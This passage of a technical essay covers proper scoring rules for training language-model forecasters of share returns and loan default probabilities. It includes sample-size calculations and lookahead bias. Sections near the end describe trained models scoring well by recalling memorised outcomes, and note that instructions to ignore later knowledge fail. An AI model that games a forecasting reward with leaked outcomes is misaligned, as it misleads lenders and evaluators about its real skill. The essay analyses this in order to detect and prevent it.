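A rerun could ask the models for a 90% interval and score it with the interval score, or ask for a whole distribution and score it with the CRPS. The model could then report the large moves that are possible without having to pick one. For the share that moves 5% either way, the honest distribution has an expected CRPS of 2.5, where lower is better, compared with 4.9 for a forecast of exactly +5% and 5.0 for one of exactly +0.1%.

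The most informative comparison would be with a simple benchmark, the distribution of each share's past returns adjusted for recent volatility. In the study of GPT-4o, past returns gave better calibrated intervals than the model did, even without that adjustment. The model's 80% intervals contained 69% of the returns that followed, while intervals taken directly from past returns contained 78%. If the trained stock model only matched the benchmark, its gains on the original reward would probably come from learning volatility. If it beat the benchmark, the researchers could replace the center of its distributions with the long-run average and score them again. The change in the score would show how much the model's forecasts of direction contributed.

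The 412 unselected tasks should be enough to detect intervals half as wide as they should be, which takes about 46 independent months. They are far too few to detect a small skill at forecasting average returns. With normally distributed returns and the log density score, detecting an R-squared of 1% would take about 2,500 independent returns. The researchers could create many more tasks from the same data, but because shares tend to move together, the tasks would need to cover many more months as well as more shares.

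Training on the CRPS is also practical. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it give 12 separate numerical forecasts for each question and treating them as one distribution. Each forecast's reward was the amount by which including it improved the CRPS of the set. A forecast far from the outcome could therefore receive a higher reward than a closer one if it covered a possibility that the others missed. Compared with rewarding each forecast for its own squared error, this raised the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.66 for program speed and from 0.92 to 0.96 for memory use. Returns are much noisier than either quantity, so the gains might not carry over.

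Park and colleagues use the ordinary CRPS. With 12 independent draws and normal returns, the distribution that scores best has a standard deviation about 15% too small. An investor copying this design should use the fair CRPS instead, which avoids this bias and is safe here because the model writes each forecast without seeing the others.

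## Forecasts over years

A lender that makes a five-year loan today waits up to five years to learn whether the borrower will repay it. The lender will probably have replaced a model before it can compute the reward for that model's five-year default probabilities. Independent outcomes are also scarce, because twenty years of records contain only four five-year periods that don't overlap, and the same economy affects every loan in a period. Meanwhile, interest rates, lending standards and customers change, so the reward may fit the model to conditions that no longer exist.

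### Four hundred years of returns

Long horizons are hardest on forecasts of the average return. Suppose one forecaster expects the share market to return 4% a year on average, another expects 6%, and the second is right. Yearly returns are independent, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 16%. After n years, the average return has a standard error of 16/√n percentage points. For a one-sided 5% test to reject 4% in 80% of cases, the gap of 2 points has to equal 2.487 standard errors, so

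n = (2.487 × 16 / 2)² ≈ 396.

That is about 400 years. Showing from the two forecasters' scores that the 6% forecaster's lead isn't luck takes four times as long, or about 1,580 years, because under squared error that forecaster is ahead whenever the average return exceeds 5%, which leaves a margin of only one point. The 4% forecaster has the better score 42% of the time over a ten-year record, and still 33% of the time over 50 years.

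Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the accuracy of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the record, so recording returns more often doesn't improve the estimate. With logarithmic returns, the average is the logarithm of the last price minus that of the first, divided by the number of years, and the prices in between cancel out. More frequent recording does improve estimates of volatility, because every observation adds information about how far prices typically move. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a 52-year record with a volatility of 16%.

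| Returns observed | Error in the average | Error in the volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Monthly | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Daily | 2.2 | 0.10 |

Distinguishing 20% volatility from 16% takes about 62 returns, or three months of daily data. A model rewarded with an interval score can therefore learn the spread of returns fairly quickly, but the investor has to supply the long-run average from another source.

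The market's average yearly gain over the riskless interest rate is itself uncertain. Merton fitted three models to US returns from 1926 to 1978 and got estimates of 8.3%, 10.4% and 12.0%. He thought it unlikely that the data could reject any of the models. The 400-year figure also assumes that conditions stay constant, whereas the market's volatility averaged 27.9% a year up to 1946 and 13.8% afterwards.

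Observing many shares at once helps with some forecasts. Suppose each share has an annual volatility of 30% and any two have a correlation of 0.28. Distinguishing a mean annual return of 4% from one of 6% takes about 1,390 years with one share and about 390 years with the average of 500 shares. Adding more shares barely reduces the time further, because they all move with the market.

Forecasts of differences between shares take much less time to test, because the market's movement cancels out. If a model expects one group of 250 shares to beat another by 2 points a year, the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the same calculation gives 8 years. In practice it would take longer, since shares of companies in the same industry also move together. Still, an investor would learn far more from rewarding forecasts of returns relative to the market than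 from rewarding forecasts of the market itself.

### Paying for a five-year PD one year at a time

A lender can shorten part of the wait by asking for a PD for each year. Let h₁ to h₅ be the reported PDs for the five years, each for borrowers who haven't defaulted before that year begins. The forecast probability of a default in year 3 is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × h₃,

and the log score if that default happens is

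ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln h₃.

These three terms are the ordinary yearly log scores for a borrower who kept paying in years 1 and 2 and defaulted in year 3. A borrower who never defaults has five terms, all of the same form as the first.

With a PD of 2% every year, the probability of surviving five years is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the five-year PD is 9.6%. If a borrower defaults in year 3, the yearly rewards are −0.020, −0.020 and −3.912. They add up to −3.952, the logarithm of 1.92%, which is the forecast probability of surviving two years and defaulting in the third. If the borrower survives all five years, the rewards add up to −0.101, the logarithm of 90.4%.

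The lender can score each year's PD as soon as that year ends. To get the expected total, multiply each year's expected log score by the probability that the borrower reaches that year, then add up the results. If the loan's terms don't depend on the reported PDs, neither does the probability of reaching a year. Each year's expected score is therefore highest for the honest PD, and the reward stays proper. Yearly Brier scores are proper for the same reason, but they don't add up to a Brier score for the five-year PD.

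Splitting the score to include the date of default adds almost no evidence compared with scoring only whether the borrower defaulted within five years. If the true yearly PD is 2% and a rival forecaster reports 1%, the test used earlier needs about 800 independent loans with either method.

Yearly labels let the lender use more recent loans. A loan made three years ago has no five-year label unless it has already defaulted, but it has up to three yearly ones. Within one calendar year, the lender can also score the first-year PDs of new loans and the fifth-year PDs of loans made four years earlier, but these are all forecasts for the year ahead. A forecast made today for the fifth year of a new loan still takes five years to score and is the most exposed to changes in the economy.

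### Loans that end early

Yearly scores also handle loans that leave the books because the borrower repays early or the lender sells them. For example, a lender has 1,000 loans with a yearly PD of 2%, and half of the borrowers still paying after one year then repay in full. By the end of year 5, about 58 borrowers have defaulted. Counting the 490 early repayments as five-year successes gives a five-year PD of 5.8%, and leaving them out gives 11.4%. Scoring each loan only for the years it was outstanding gives the correct rate of 2% a year.

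Statisticians call such records right-censored. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that the log score for them is strictly proper if the time of default is independent of the time the record ends. Borrowers whose finances improve often refinance, which breaks this condition. Suppose half the borrowers have a yearly PD of 1% and half 3%, and the safer half refinance elsewhere after a year. The model learns a PD of 2% for year 1 and 3% for year 2. Each is right for the loans that remain that year, but together they imply a two-year PD of 4.9% for a new borrower, when the true figure is 4.0%. This error would be smaller if the loan file included information that predicts refinancing.

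Other scores need more care with incomplete records. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) finds that several common scores, including versions of the Brier score and the CRPS, are improper when follow-up can end before the event. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) repairs them by converting each forecast into a forecast of the data the lender would actually see, then scoring that. The repair also requires early endings to be unrelated to default risk, given the forecaster's information. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that the log score can be strictly proper when a forecast divides time into steps, as yearly PDs do. The log score is the simplest choice for a lender that only needs yearly PDs.

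### Overlapping windows

Banks with short histories often measure a one-year default rate every quarter. Neighboring windows then share nine months, and the same default can count in four windows. European rules let banks average either overlapping or separate windows when they estimate a long-run PD.

An ordinary test would treat 32 quarterly default rates as 32 independent years. Kurth, Nendel and Streicher (2023), in *A Hypothesis Test for the Long-Term Calibration in Rating Systems*, derive a correction. If a borrower's PD stays constant, the covariance between its outcomes in two windows is

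w × PD × (1 − PD),

where w is the fraction of a year that the windows share.

In their example, a rating grade has a PD of 2% and 50 borrowers at each of 32 quarterly dates.

| Assumption | Variance of the average default rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ignored | 0.0000123 | 0.35 points |
| Five borrowers leave the grade each quarter | 0.0000413 | 0.64 points |
| The same borrowers throughout | 0.0000471 | 0.69 points |

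Dividing the first variance by the last shows that the 32 windows contain about as much evidence as 8 separate years, which is close to the period they cover. Allowing for the overlap almost doubles the range of default rates that the test accepts. Even this range is too narrow in a recession, because Kurth and colleagues assume that borrowers default independently of one another.

If a training set includes a five-year window starting every quarter, the same default can appear in 20 windows. The score remains proper, but there are far fewer distinct outcomes than examples. If a borrower's windows are split between the training and test sets, the model can also do well on the test by remembering the borrower. The lender should keep all of a borrower's windows in the same set.

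### Several forecasts of one event

Scoring several forecasts against the same outcome is still worthwhile if the available information changes between them. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, their Polymarket forecaster, on 1,028 events at several dates each, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. They scored every forecast against the event's final outcome.

Forecasts made on different dates can all be properly scored against the same outcome. On each date, the honest forecast given the information then available has the best expected score. The expected total is the sum of these expected scores, so honest forecasts also give the best expected total. This holds even if the dates aren't independent, but it requires that the model's evidence reveal nothing about the outcome beyond what was public on the forecast date.

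To see what the extra dates contributed, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same events with only one date per event. The table gives Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, for two sets of later questions, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX.

| Training | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

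Training on one date per event produced 60% of the improvement on Forecast-Dojo and 86% on FutureX. The additional dates helped early forecasts most, lowering the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This pattern is promising for long horizons, although half of the training forecasts were made no more than eight days ahead.

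The single-date version had the same number of answers per training step, so it repeated each task almost four times as often, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Ye and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling whole events, keeping all of an event's dates together. For Forecast-Dojo's 230 events, the 95% ranges are 0.574 to 0.677 with several dates and 0.619 to 0.714 with one, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

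Forecasting the same loans on more dates doesn't add independent outcomes. At a PD of 1%, 1,028 loans would contain about ten defaults, however many times the lender asked for a forecast. A model could learn from monthly forecasts how to respond to a missed payment or a falling bank balance, but it couldn't learn much more about the overall level of risk.

### Training on the past

Training on past cases with known outcomes removes the need to wait years to score a forecast. A lender can take a loan file from 2015, hide everything dated later, ask the model for a five-year forecast and score it immediately.

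Turtel and colleagues tested this approach over short horizons in *Future-as-Label*. They generated 5,120 yes-or-no training questions from news articles, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw only articles published by the forecast date. A separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. The reward was the log score, and training omitted GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. The test questions, dated from February 2025, included 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated in the same way as the training set.

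| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Answering 50% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the untrained model did barely better. Training cut its score on the Metaculus questions by 27%, and it then outperformed a model seven times as large.

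Turtel and colleagues state that every training event came after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Qwen3 came out in late April 2025, after all the training forecast dates and some of the possible test dates. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a model's release date as its cutoff, and by that standard Qwen3's original training data could have included some of the outcomes. The versions without forecasting training would have had the same original data, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, though forecasting training could have made the model better at using memorized outcomes.

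With short horizons, researchers can avoid the problem by training only on events after the model's release. Ye and colleagues' base model was released on July 28, 2025, and their training forecasts begin on August 1. Under the same rule, a model released in 2026 couldn't begin training on complete outcomes for five-year loans until 2031. Historical training on long horizons therefore has to use years already covered by the model's pretraining data.

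### When the model already knows the outcome

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how much a model has memorized about share prices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, but no news, and asked whether the share rose or fell. The model could also answer "don't know". In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. For that date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

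The model then rated headlines from years covered by its training data. A one-step improvement in its rating was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was 0.067 points, or about 32%, larger when the model's confidence that it remembered the day was one standard deviation higher. In forecasts of company investment, the corresponding increase was 12%.

The extra effect on returns vanished in 2024, after the model's training data ended. This fits the memory explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the model's reported recall of 2024 was almost zero, which left little variation in recall from which to measure any effect.

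Small amounts of memory can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large, so the Brier score falls by

1 − (1 − w)²

of its original value. Moving halfway removes 75% of the penalty, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%.

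Recall improves forecasts most for surprising outcomes that received a lot of coverage, such as the failure of a well-known company. Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 2% default, and partial recall of five of those defaults raises the model's forecasts for them from 2% to 51%. Its total Brier penalty falls by 18%. Correctly separating equal numbers of 2% and 6% borrowers lowers the penalty by only about 1%. A proper score rewards any information that improves the forecast, so training would favor recalling famous failures over analyzing accounts.

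### Keeping the outcome out

The simplest defense is to tell the model to ignore everything it knows about what happened after the forecast date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that they fail. It measured the difference in Brier scores between questions from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie show that such a difference alone can't measure memory, because a model's legitimate knowledge also becomes less useful as events move further from its cutoff. They tested five leading models on earlier and later questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061, although none could have memorized the answers. Other researchers have found that models still recall economic figures when told to respect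 a past date, so that instruction is probably unreliable, though the exact size of the failure is unclear.

Hiding names works better for some loans than others. A private person's car loan rarely appears in a language model's training text, so removing the name and address should prevent most direct recall of the outcome. A large company may still be recognizable from its products or accounts. Gao and colleagues consider masking names useful but incomplete.

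Even with names removed from a loan file, a model may still know how the economy developed after the loan was made. Given an anonymous file from early 2007, it may raise every default probability because it knows that a financial crisis followed. The score would reward this, although the model has no such knowledge when it forecasts next year's defaults. Removing the date as well would prevent this, but it would also hide the economic conditions that a lender needs the model to consider.

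A model that doesn't remember an outcome can still find it through search tools. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later material can pass through date filters. Its system checks the claims in an answer and, if any rely on information from after the forecast date, makes the model try again with permitted evidence. The resulting drop in accuracy indicates how much of the original accuracy depended on later information. A lender can check its own loan files more easily, because it usually knows when staff added each document.

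The most thorough defense is to train the language model from scratch on text that ends before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for each yearly version. In a check of a version with a 2020 cutoff, text from after the cutoff became steadily harder to predict the later it was written. The paper also reports that knowledge of later events inflates return forecasts. A version whose text ends in 2015 could be trained on loans made that year without having seen any text about what followed, but repeating the training for every year is expensive, and the models are much weaker than current ones.

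Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate the damage rather than prevent it. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around a model's cutoff, while memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden jump in errors at that point indicates memory. They applied their methods to leading models and found one such jump. They found no significant leakage in five other cases where a simple comparison had suggested some. But the jump measures only memory of outcomes near the cutoff, so it reveals little about memory of loans from ten years earlier.

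The other method compares the model with one that has an earlier cutoff and can't know the outcomes. If both models' legitimate knowledge changes in the same way over time, any additional advantage the newer model has before its cutoff comes from memory. An older language model is a better comparison than a lender's existing scorecard, which doesn't gain from recent news as a language model does and would therefore exaggerate the leak. The older model's cutoff must come before the outcomes of the loans in the test. For five-year loans, that means a model several years out of date, which may not respond to new information in the same way as the newer one.
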